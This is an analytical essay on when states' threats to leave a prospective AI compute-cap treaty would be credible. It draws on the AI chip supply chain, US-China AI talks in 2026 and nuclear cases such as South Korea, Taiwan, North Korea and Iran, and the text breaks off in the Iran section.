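# Threats to leave an AI treaty by leading states, chip suppliers and dependent states

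## What makes a threat to leave a treaty believable

An exit threat is a state's statement that it will leave an international agreement unless the other parties concede something or stop pressuring it. States can make such threats because most treaties allow members to leave. A withdrawal clause sets out how a party may lawfully leave, and it usually requires a notice period between the announcement and the exit taking effect. The best-known case in arms control is North Korea's 2003 announcement that it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

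No treaty yet caps the development of artificial intelligence. One common proposal is a compute cap, a limit on the processing power ("compute") that anyone may use to train an AI model. Training at the largest scale takes many thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for training and running large models. Only a few firms in a few countries can make them. A state that left an AI treaty might therefore lose access to the chips it would need to do what the treaty had forbidden, which could make its threat to leave less believable.

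A threat to leave is credible to the extent that others believe the state would carry it out. Its leverage is what the state can extract by making it, which depends on how much the exit would hurt the remaining members. A small state with no AI industry might convince everyone that it was about to leave and still win no concessions.

### When leaving would pay

Others have reason to believe an exit threat if leaving looks better for the state than staying. Let W stand for the value of freedom outside the treaty, assuming that foreign supplies still arrive, and S for the value of staying in while the others enforce the rules. D is the loss if suppliers stop deliveries, q the chance that they do stop, and P every other punishment, from sanctions to a damaged reputation. The state would leave if

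W > S + qD + P

and its threat is credible to the extent that the other parties think this holds.

Some invented numbers show how supplies affect whether a threat is credible. Take W = 10, S = 4 and P = 2. Before counting supplies, leaving beats staying by 4, so the threat is credible as long as qD is below 4. A state that buys little abroad might have D = 1. Even if suppliers are certain to cut it off (q = 1), the right-hand side is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, and others should believe the threat. For a heavy importer with D = 6 and q still at 1, the sum is 12 and the threat is a bluff. If suppliers are only half likely to cut off the same importer (q = 0.5), the sum falls to 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 and its threat is credible again. The threat stops being credible once q reaches 4/6, or about 0.67.

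So dependence alone does not settle whether a threat to leave is believable. A dependent state, one that must obtain chips or other vital inputs from abroad, has a high D, but its suppliers determine q. A supplier loses sales if it cuts off a customer, so its threat to stop deliveries has to pass the same kind of test. Even a single government can be undecided about whether to sell, as American policy on chips for China suggests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured sales and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has taken a harder line, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). President Trump said in November 2026 that he wanted to sell only older chips and could accept selling none, though he added that China would then make its own.

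The risk that deters a state from leaving is only the part that leaving would cause. Suppose the chance of a cut-off is 0.5 for a member and 0.6 for a state that has left. With D = 6, exit then adds 0.6 to the expected loss, where a naive reading of the formula would charge it with 3.6. A supplier that withholds chips from a state regardless of its conduct has spent its deterrent in advance. (This treats the loss as equal inside and outside the treaty. A state that meant to train models above the cap would miss the chips more once it was out.)

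Pressure to comply can also change whether a threat is believable. For the heavy importer facing a certain cut-off, the threat was a bluff at 12 against 10. If the other parties step up inspections and penalties until S drops from 4 to 1, the sum falls to 9 and the threat becomes believable. D can fall too, since a state can stockpile chips or learn to make them. A long notice period gives the state time to stockpile, but suppliers can use the same months to stop shipping.

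Outsiders cannot observe W directly, and a state that wants concessions has an incentive to overstate it. Speeches are therefore weak evidence. Formal notice is stronger evidence because it starts the countdown to withdrawal. Buying several years' worth of spare chips is stronger still, because it costs money and lowers D whatever the government later says. The condition also assumes that others can check compliance. If they cannot, a state may do better by staying in the treaty and cheating than by threatening to leave.

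### When a believed threat is worth anything

The other parties have reason to give way to a state's threat only if they would lose more from its exit (L) than from conceding (C). If they are unsure whether the state would leave, they should multiply L by p, the probability that it leaves if they refuse, and concede only if pL > C. For example, if L is 8 and C is 3, they concede when they are certain the state would leave, but at p = 0.25 their expected loss from refusing is 2, so they hold out.

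Under a compute cap, L depends largely on what the state could do after leaving. If its developers could soon train models above the cap, their work would undo what the remaining members' restraint had achieved. A state's breakout time is how long it needs to reach the forbidden capability after it stops complying. The shorter that time, the larger the loss and the less time the others have to respond. A state with no strong developers could still do damage if it made something that developers elsewhere needed, because it could sell to anyone after leaving. C is hard to estimate because other dissatisfied members would see what the threat had gained and might try the same.

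Losing a member can help an organisation. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) point out that departing states are usually outliers in their policies, so the remaining members may find it easier to agree. They also find that the exit of a founding member raises the risk that the organisation dies. Under a compute cap, easier agreement would be little help if the state that left could build what the remaining members had agreed not to build.

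### How often states carry out the threat

The broadest count of exits from international organisations comes from the same work, in which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found 488 since 1914, across 198 countries and 534 organisations. The total includes suspensions, in which the organisation pushes the member out, but around 80 per cent are withdrawals, with 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. They also report that, by some calculations, states carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave.

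The 90 per cent of threats that did not end in exit include some that worked, so they cannot all be counted as bluffs. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained lower costs and dropped the threat before the waiting period ran out. A state deciding whether to concede needs to know how often states leave when their demands are refused. That share must be higher than one in ten if some of the others stayed because they got what they wanted, but it cannot be calculated from the 90 per cent figure alone.

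The findings on who leaves are more useful for AI. States that are losing power relative to others are more likely to withdraw, because they expect their bargaining position to get worse and prefer to force a decision now. Rising states have reason to wait, since they will negotiate from a stronger position later. These findings concern national power in general, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork, but the reasoning fits. A state whose developers are falling behind would be tempted to threaten early, while one that is building its own chip industry can expect D to be lower in a few years and might wait until then to threaten.

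They also find no systematic link between tough enforcement mechanisms and withdrawal, whereas in the worked example above harder enforcement made exit more likely. This may be because states likely to resent strict rules never join strict organisations. The finding also concerns how an organisation is designed, while S in the formula falls when the other states press a particular state at a particular moment. Still, it is a reason to doubt that strict enforcement alone would drive most members out of an AI treaty.

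P should include the damage that leaving does to a state's reputation. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, withdrawal makes a state look like a less reliable partner to both governments and investors. This damage need not last, since about half of the states that withdraw later return to the same organisation. Threats also become less believable when a state repeatedly makes them without leaving. Most organisations impose a waiting period of six months to a year, during which the state can change its mind and the other members can make it an offer.

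Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025), whose count covers only regional organisations such as the European Union, record more than 120 threats to withdraw since 1945 and over 50 actual exits. The ratio of exits to threats is roughly 42 per cent, four times the share that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas imply.

Most of the gap probably arises because the figures measure different things. The 90 per cent figure is based on the outcomes of individual threats, whereas the regional totals count threats and exits separately and so include exits that no threat preceded. If 20 of the 50 exits came without warning, only 30 of the 120 threats ended in exit, or 25 per cent. The follow-through rate also depends on how threats are counted. If a president attacks an alliance in ten speeches, one coder may record ten threats and another only one, and the higher count lowers the rate. States may also be more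 likely to carry out threats to leave regional bodies, because they can sometimes form another with their neighbours. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, for example, left the Economic Community of West African States and set up their own alliance. None of these explanations is backed by numbers. The safest reading is that states carry out a minority of exit threats, and that 42 per cent is nearer an upper limit than an estimate.

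Panke and colleagues found in their case studies that organisations facing threats and exits often responded by strengthening their institutions. A government that threatens to leave in order to loosen the rules may therefore end up with tighter rules.

Neither dataset is a close match for an AI treaty. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, which excludes any pact between the United States and China alone. Many of the organisations deal with matters such as postal charges or tropical timber, where both W and L are far from what they would be for a technology that governments regard as decisive for their security.

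### Who holds each step of the AI supply chain

D and q depend on who makes each part of the AI chip supply chain. An AI chip starts as a design, which a specialised factory prints onto silicon as circuits. The factory needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to make the most advanced chips. The finished processor sits beside high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Server makers assemble the chips into racks, and data centre owners either use them or rent them out over the internet as cloud capacity.

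The market shares below for design, fabrication and lithography come from If Anyone Builds It, a campaign website that publishes a draft treaty restricting AI development. Its backers have an interest in showing that the chip supply chain is concentrated enough to police, but the concentration they describe is not seriously disputed.

| Step | Who holds it | Home state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, for the vast majority of AI chips | United States |
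| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | TSMC, with about 90 per cent of the market | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Cloud rental | Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest firms | United States |

Fabrication is even more concentrated than the 90 per cent figure suggests. Most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, the five-nanometre node, which probably only two or three plants can run. Japanese firms supply other machines and materials that chip factories need. Each of these inputs is a chokepoint, meaning that few suppliers make it and buyers cannot quickly replace it. A state that can lawfully stop the supply of one is a chokepoint holder.

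How quickly a cut-off does harm depends on what is cut off. A cloud provider can close an account in an afternoon. Chips already in a buyer's own data centre keep running, so the loss builds up as they age. *If Anyone Builds It* puts their working life at only a few years. Losing access to lithography machines does harm more slowly still, since an existing factory can keep producing chips for many years if somebody maintains its equipment. A state that rents its compute therefore faces nearly all of D at once, while one that owns a large stock of chips has time to find other suppliers after leaving.

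Only the United States is both a leading state, meaning one whose developers have the most capable models, and a chokepoint holder. American firms have the most capable models, and China comes second. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent called the two countries "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold chokepoints but have no developers at that level. China does have such developers, but American controls keep the most advanced chips from it.

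This gives the United States an unusual position in both conditions. W is high because its firms would be the first to gain from a lifted cap, and L is high because restraint by others would mean little unless American firms were also restrained. The United States also controls several of the supplies that others might want to withhold. But Nvidia needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines to get its chips made, so D is above zero even for the United States. The value of q is uncertain because it is unclear whether Taiwan or the Netherlands would ever cut off the United States to defend a treaty.

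China's exit would also hurt the others, and American policy alone already puts China's chip supply at high risk. The best Nvidia chip that it can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier model, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said that Chinese firms were ordering few H200s while they tried to build their own chips. He thought that effort was probably "many years behind", though as the official defending the export controls he has an interest in saying so. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again and extended them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Days later Trump said that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, KJZZ reports. If he carries that out, governments that had hoped to host American cloud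 capacity would be cut off from it for reasons unrelated to any treaty or breach.

### What the United States and China have agreed

As of early December 2026, the two governments have a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and some statements of principle, but no agreement that limits how capable an AI model may be.

In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Chinese officials said the two countries would pursue talks on AI, but little had come of it by mid-September, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

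On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc reports that he presented this as a means of communication, not as anything like a treaty. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

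Trump and Xi adopted the incident channel at their Washington summit a few days later. They also set up a regular exchange on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Americans call the exchange the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. Weeks later, before the leaders met again, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* noted that outside observers were still asking what would count as an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

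That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides described it differently. Bessent said the next day that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xi was broader and vaguer, reportedly saying that the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems. Nine days after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)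 reported that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, in the same week that he rejected global regulation of the technology. On 3 December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that the two leaders were due to meet again within days.

Few people expect these contacts to lead to a binding limit soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued in September that China had already refused to slow down and that nobody could verify any promise it made, the Associated Press reports. Each government is also gathering partners. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of countries cooperating on AI supply chains, and in July China launched an AI governance organisation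 with 29 founding members. If either group became a supplier in its own right, a state that quit an agreement backed by the other could turn to it for supplies, and that state's D would shrink.

For now, neither Washington nor Beijing can make much of a threat to leave, because their dialogue doesn't limit either country's models. The decision to keep chip controls out of the September talks matters more for a future treaty. Under present policy, China faces chip restrictions whatever it does about AI safety, so the threat of losing American chips could do little to keep it in an agreement. That threat would work only if Washington first offered China better chips for staying in, and on 16 November it moved in the opposite direction.

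## South Korea and Taiwan, whose nuclear programmes needed American supplies

In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan both worked secretly towards nuclear weapons. Both relied on the United States for military protection and for much of their civil nuclear industry, and Washington used that reliance to stop them.

South Korea hinted that it might build a bomb and Taiwan quietly tried to build one, but neither government threatened to leave a treaty. Their cases are relevant to exit threats because an NPT member that wants the bomb must either leave or cheat, and either choice puts its foreign supplies at risk. Unlike in a formal exit, there was no notice period in which to bargain. The United States also had troops in South Korea and could threaten to stop defending it, whereas the Netherlands has no comparable leverage over the buyers of its lithography machines.

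### South Korea's French plant

President Park Chung-hee wanted nuclear weapons because he doubted that American troops would stay in South Korea. In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from the country, and Park then began a secret weapons programme, the 890 Project. In *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, Burr (2017) uses declassified American documents to reconstruct what followed.

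The project needed plutonium. Reactors create it in their fuel, but a reprocessing plant must chemically separate it from the rest of the spent fuel before it can be used in a weapon. Seoul negotiated to buy such a plant from France. By autumn 1974 American officials knew about the talks and had heard that Park had told Korean journalists he wanted bombs by 1977. They thought 1980 was more likely, and a January 1975 study estimated that it could take up to ten years.

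South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, largely because Canada had made ratification a condition of selling it power reactors. From then on, Park could not lawfully have completed a weapon without renouncing the treaty, and international inspectors would probably have noticed any plutonium production. In June he told The Washington Post that South Korea would have to start developing its own nuclear weapons if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. *Falling-out of nuclear suppliers* opens its history of the dispute with that interview.

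The United States approached the other suppliers before it confronted South Korea. A French official said there was little money in reprocessing and that France would accept cancellation if someone reimbursed the contractor, Saint-Gobain. Canada negotiated a veto over reprocessing any fuel used in its reactors. The United States claimed the same right over fuel from American reactors, and South Korea accepted that reading of their agreement. The French plant would then have had little fuel it could lawfully process, even if it had been finished.

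Ambassador Richard Sneider then asked the South Koreans to cancel. On 8 September 1975 the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, refused. He said the plant was for study only and that Japan was doing the same without having joined the NPT. Sneider answered that Seoul was endangering an American loan for its second power reactor, Kori-2. On 23 October Lho refused again.

*Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975), a State Department memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, contains the clearest statement of what Washington was prepared to withhold. Habib and Lord proposed to warn Seoul that it would lose $249 million in credits for the Kori-2 reactor and perhaps future government cooperation on nuclear energy. They did not propose to break existing fuel contracts, end private nuclear trade or threaten the security relationship. Fuel supplies were still in some doubt, because the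 first American shipment for South Korea's other reactor, Kori-1, needed an export licence, and a State Department cable reported that members of Congress were asking what control the United States would have over reprocessing of the fuel.

Habib and Lord saw "an element of bluff" in the South Korean position and thought that Seoul expected Washington to give way. Washington had an advantage on the loan. The relevant committees of Congress had already warned that they were unlikely to approve the money unless Seoul dropped the plant, so the administration could hardly have backed down on its own. But French firms were also discussing reactor sales with Seoul, and Habib and Lord conceded that American leverage shrank as other suppliers became available.

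Kissinger chose stronger pressure on 2 December. Six weeks later South Korea's deputy prime minister said his government had come a "long way" towards reversing the purchase and asked the Americans not to rush it, according to the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing*. Park ended the talks with France that January and suspended the whole weapons programme in December 1976, though some of the work later continued, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*.

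It is hard to know how much of this the reactor money achieved. The journalist Don Oberdorfer, quoted in Volpe's *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), wrote that Washington threatened to put the entire security relationship in doubt, a threat Habib and Lord had left out of their November plan. If he is right, the loss of supplies alone may not have been enough. The History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* credits Canadian and French help as well as American pressure. Had France been eager to replace the American reactors, the loss of Kori-2 would have hurt much less, so French cooperation kept D, as defined earlier, high.

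None of this changed Park's reasons for wanting a bomb. Burr reports that two of Kissinger's staff had warned him that the basic incentives would remain after the plant was cancelled.

### Taiwan's research reactor

Taiwan had a Canadian-built research reactor well suited to making plutonium, and it relied on the United States for power reactors and their fuel. In November 1973 its foreign minister reaffirmed to the American embassy that Taiwan would not acquire a reprocessing plant, according to a cable listed in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller. American officials remained suspicious, and in 1976 and 1977 they pressed Taiwan again, got it to promise not to reprocess and sent experts to look at its facilities.

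Taiwan resumed the work in secret in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States with evidence of the work. Washington demanded that Taiwan close the research reactor, and Taiwan shut it down that year.

Taiwan depended on American support throughout, yet it took more than a decade of pressure to end the programme. Julia Macdonald offers two explanations in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*. Taiwan's leaders may have thought they could hide the work, or they may have believed the American threats but carried on because they feared that the United States would abandon them even if they complied. Under the second explanation, Taiwan's position resembled China's present position on American chips.

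### Why successful threats are hard to see

Two cases cannot show whether dependent states usually give way. Miller tested the idea using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. According to his book, sanctions against weapons programmes already under way succeeded in 3 of 22 cases, or about 14 per cent. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

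Miller argues that this figure hides most of the effect. A government considering a weapons programme will first ask whether the United States would punish it and how much that would hurt. Those with the most to lose never start, so they don't appear in a list of sanctioned states. Because of this selection effect, the list contains mainly governments that expected sanctions and had decided to put up with them.

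Suppose ten states want a bomb. Eight depend heavily on the United States and drop the idea once they believe the United States would impose sanctions. The other two have few American ties and go ahead despite sanctions. Counting only the sanctions imposed would show no successes in two attempts, although the threat of sanctions had deterred eight of the ten states.

For the threat to work, the state must be dependent and must also believe that the punishment will come. Miller dates that belief to the late 1970s, after Congress had passed laws that committed the United States to punish states for certain steps towards a weapon. Since then, he finds, sanctions have deterred dependent states from starting programmes but have not halted those under way. South Korea and Taiwan are consistent with this finding, although they gave up existing programmes, because both had begun before the laws passed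 and had not expected the punishment. Sanctions can also stop a programme already under way if they turn out harsher than the government had expected, which is how Miller explains Iraq's retreat.

The same sorting should affect exit threats under an AI treaty. Governments that could not manage without their chip supply would often keep quiet, so the threats made would come disproportionately from states able to carry them out. The effect would probably be weaker than in Miller's data, because giving a speech about leaving is far easier than pursuing a weapons programme.

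His measure of dependence is also much broader than supplies, covering trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country. A state that relied on the United States for chips and little else would have less to lose than South Korea did in 1975.

### What Miller's critics dispute

In the 1970s, when sanctions laws changed, the main exporters of nuclear technology also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to restrain sales of the most sensitive equipment. Macdonald argues that this makes the effect of American sanctions hard to isolate. Miller replies that a shortage of equipment should have held back every buyer, whereas the decline in new weapons programmes was concentrated among America's friends. No state firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons programme since the late 1970s, while several other states have.

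Jayita Sarkar, another of the reviewers in Saunders and colleagues, doubts that Washington controlled the suppliers at all. European firms wanted to export, and their governments often let them. Miller concedes that European allies sold enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, including Taiwan and Pakistan, but says there has been no clear case of a state-backed European sale since. Sarkar also lists exceptions that Washington made for its own convenience. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan's help and gave it military aid while Pakistan's nuclear programme continued. Miller regards such cases as departures from a policy that was strict overall. But they matter a great deal to a state deciding whether to defy a supplier, because they show that q can fall sharply when the supplier needs the customer for something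 else.

Andrew Coe objects that if Washington had let its friends have the bomb, Moscow would have let its own friends have it too, and that the superpowers therefore colluded to stop everyone. Miller disputes this history, especially what prompted the United States to back a universal ban. Neither version helps much in judging a supplier that acts alone. A state that lost American nuclear supplies in the 1970s could not count on the Soviet Union to replace them, whereas a state that lost American chips might be able to count on China if China became a major exporter.

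The NPT entered into force in 1970, only a few years before the sanctions laws, and Matthew Fuhrmann suspects that it caused some of the effect Miller attributes to the laws. Miller finds that ratification and dependence each reduced the chance that a state would seek the bomb. He adds that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty existed but the laws did not. This is fair evidence that the treaty was not enough by itself, though it covers only six years.

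Miller accepts Macdonald's complaint that he infers governments' beliefs mostly from their actions. His finding that dependence deters is still his best-supported claim, and several of his critics accept it. It remains unclear how much of the deterrence came from supplies rather than from troops and aid.

### Too little capability and too much

A state can also use an unfinished nuclear programme to bargain, by offering to stop in return for concessions. In *Threatening Proliferation* (2018), the political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that such a state needs both a believable threat to build the bomb and a believable promise not to build it if it gets what it wants. Volpe calls the range in which it can make both the "Goldilocks zone".

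Below that zone, the threat is not credible. Volpe's main example is South Korea in 1975, which had signed a contract for a reprocessing plant but did not yet have one, so the United States could remove the threat by stopping the sale. Export restrictions keep states at this stage for longer. Japan, which had foreign help, took eight years to start operating its first centrifuge plant for enriching uranium, while Iran, which had to buy parts illicitly, took seventeen.

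A state enters the zone when it can first produce the material for a bomb. Volpe's examples include Japan, which linked its nuclear future to the return of Okinawa from American control in the 1960s. As a programme grows beyond that point, the promise becomes harder to believe. A government that could make a bomb's worth of material within weeks could break its word before anyone could respond, so others will demand that it dismantle more and admit more inspectors. The programme has also become more valuable at home, so the government is less willing to accept those demands.

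Dependence on suppliers makes a state's threat to leave less credible, but it makes the state's promise to stay more credible, because suppliers can punish it for breaking its word. Volpe notes that Japan's many reactors gave foreign suppliers this kind of leverage over it. Similarly, if a chip importer threatened to leave an AI treaty, others would readily believe that it would stay if they met its demands, but doubt that it would leave if they refused. A state with a large stock of chips and developers close to the compute cap would have the opposite problem, because others would doubt its promise to stay.

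Volpe's theory rests on a handful of episodes, nearly all with the United States as the target, so it explains the trade-off better than it shows where the zone begins and ends. South Korea tested the lower end again in January 2023, when President Yoon Suk-yeol suggested that it might need its own nuclear weapons. He also said that Seoul would go on relying on American protection, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Playing With Proliferation* (2024) judged that he was trying to influence talks with Washington more than announcing a plan. In April the two governments issued the Washington Declaration, which *Limited Leverage* (Panda and Volpe 2024) describes as an exchange: Seoul reaffirmed that it would not build the bomb, and Washington strengthened its security assurances. Few people can have thought that South Korea was about to leave the NPT, but the United States had a great deal to lose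 if it did and gave up little by reassuring Seoul, so even a small chance of exit could justify the concession.

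## North Korea's exit from the nuclear treaty and Iran's threats to follow

North Korea is the only state that has left the NPT. Iranian officials have hinted at leaving since at least 2005, and more openly since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran is still a member. Neither country relied on American nuclear supplies as South Korea and Taiwan did, so suppliers could do much less to stop either.

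### A withdrawal in two steps

North Korea reluctantly joined the NPT in December 1985 because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of help with nuclear research, as du Preez and Potter explain in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (2003). Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that members' nuclear material stays in peaceful use, began work there in 1992. Their measurements suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused their request to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and in February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

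A state withdrawing from the NPT must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and must state the "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk. In its 1993 notice, North Korea cited an American military exercise with South Korea and the demand for inspections. It suspended the withdrawal in a joint statement with the United States on 11 June 1993, one day before the exit would have taken effect. *Reprieve but not a pardon*, an article in Arms Control Today, welcomed the extra time but noted that the problem remained.

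For the next year North Korea let inspectors do little more than maintain their seals and cameras. In May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had made earlier. According to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*, the United States was preparing to attack the reactor and the plutonium plant when former President Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang that June. His visit led to negotiations and, on 21 October 1994, to the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactors and its reprocessing plant and promised to dismantle them eventually. The United States promised heavy fuel oil, two power reactors and steps towards normal relations.

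By June 1993, North Korea's exit notice had brought it direct talks with Washington and some assurances about its security. The promises of oil and reactors came sixteen months later, after North Korea had unloaded its reactor fuel and the two countries had come close to war. In January 2003, RFE/RL described this sequence as a cycle of threats that had won concessions on energy, which probably gives the exit notice too much credit.

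The deal collapsed in late 2002. American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, but North Korea later denied making the admission. The international consortium that supplied the oil suspended deliveries from December. North Korea then ended the freeze, cut the IAEA's seals and on 27 December ordered the inspectors out.

On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, effective the next day. *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea* (2003) presented this as the end of a "moratorium" on the 1993 withdrawal. North Korea had suspended that withdrawal with one day of notice left, so by its own count it had to give only one more day. Du Preez and Potter reported that most observers thought a full three months had to pass, which would have put the exit on 10 April. The treaty's members never issued an agreed statement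 on the question. If a state may suspend its notice and resume it years later, it can use up most of the notice period while others are negotiating with it and then leave almost immediately.

North Korea's January 2003 announcement that it was leaving the treaty was partly a bargaining move. North Korea said it might reverse its decision if the United States resumed oil shipments, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNET Week in Review 10 January, 2003* (2003). The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that the Bush administration refused bilateral negotiations until North Korea had satisfied US concerns about the nuclear programme. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, three years and nine months after the announcement.

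Washington had less reason to doubt the threat in 2003 than in 1993, since North Korea had already expelled the inspectors and was restarting its plants. It probably refused to make concessions because American officials believed that North Korea had cheated on the last agreement and therefore put little value on another promise to stay. Volpe stresses this side of the bargain. The officials may also have thought that North Korea's exit would add little to the harm it was already doing as a member. In the terms used earlier, p was high but L had fallen.

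### Short of oil and food, but able to make plutonium

North Korea was in a severe economic crisis throughout. The Nautilus Institute noted in 2003 that its army was short of fuel and sometimes of food, although soldiers received both before civilians did. But North Korea could make plutonium without importing any of the things it was short of, so a broad measure of dependence such as trade or aid would make it look easier to coerce than it was.

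Most power reactors need enriched uranium, which contains a higher share of the most easily split isotope than natural uranium does. Few countries could enrich uranium in the 1980s. North Korea avoided the need for it by building a reactor at Yongbyon that used graphite to slow down neutrons and so could run on natural uranium. Bunn and Rhinelander write that it copied the reactor from a published British design and that the uranium probably came largely from its own mines. It also built a plant to process the ore and another to make the fuel rods. The reactor started up in 1986, and around 1987 North Korea began building a plant to separate plutonium from the spent fuel. South Korea had needed a French company for that last step, so Washington could stop the sale, but North Korea had no such contract to cancel.

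From the 1950s the Soviet Union trained North Korea's scientists, provided a research reactor and helped to build the first facilities at Yongbyon. In 2004 France proposed that states leaving the NPT should return the nuclear materials, equipment and technology they had acquired from abroad as members. A state cannot return training, however. Bunn and Rhinelander could not say what North Korea would have had to give up under such a rule.

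Outsiders did not know for certain whether North Korea had separated enough plutonium for a weapon. IEER's *Compliance Assessment of North Korean and U.S. Obligations Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty* estimated that the fuel North Korea removed from the reactor in the late 1980s might contain enough for one or two bombs, but found no firm information that the plutonium had been separated. Du Preez and Potter wrote that many people believed it had been, though there was no public proof. That belief was enough for the threat to work, because a government deciding whether to defy it had to allow for the chance that North Korea already had the material.

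Suppliers could withhold some things from North Korea, but leaving the treaty put few of those things at further risk. Oil shipments had already stopped a month before the exit. The two promised reactors were years from completion. Builders had poured the first concrete in August 2002, and the first key nuclear components were due in mid-2005. North Korea would have received those components only after complying fully with inspections, including inspections of its past plutonium production, which it had resisted for a decade. Because the reactors were a reward for giving up the nuclear programme, they were worth little to a government that meant to keep it.

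China was the supplier that could have changed North Korea's calculation, because the North relied on it for much of its imported food and fuel. In 1993 the other permanent members of the Security Council and most of the elected ones seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty. China objected, so the Council only called on North Korea to admit inspectors. In April 2003 China held up a statement criticising North Korea, saying it would "complicate" diplomacy, du Preez and Potter report, and the Council's members only expressed concern. These episodes involved resolutions and statements, so they are indirect evidence of whether China would have cut trade. Still, a government that would not let the Council criticise North Korea was unlikely to cut off its food or oil for long. North Korea could reasonably put q, the chance of losing those supplies, close to zero.

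Other punishments were also light. Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, concludes that leaving had no negative consequences for North Korea. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until 14 October 2006, five days after the nuclear test and more than three years after the exit.

The United States might have responded to North Korea's exit in 2003 with force, as it had prepared to do in 1994. North Korea's best protection was its conventional artillery. American planners feared that North Korean forces, some of them about 30 miles from Seoul, could quickly bombard the city. This threat to an American ally helps explain why Washington negotiated in 1994 and did not attack in 2003.

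### Iran's threats since June 2025

Bunn and Rhinelander noted in 2005 that Iranian negotiators sometimes suggested Iran would follow North Korea out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) if pressed too hard. The recent threats began after 12 June 2025, when the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iranian lawmakers responded with proposals to leave the NPT. The law that took effect in late June only suspended cooperation with the IAEA, as Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts.

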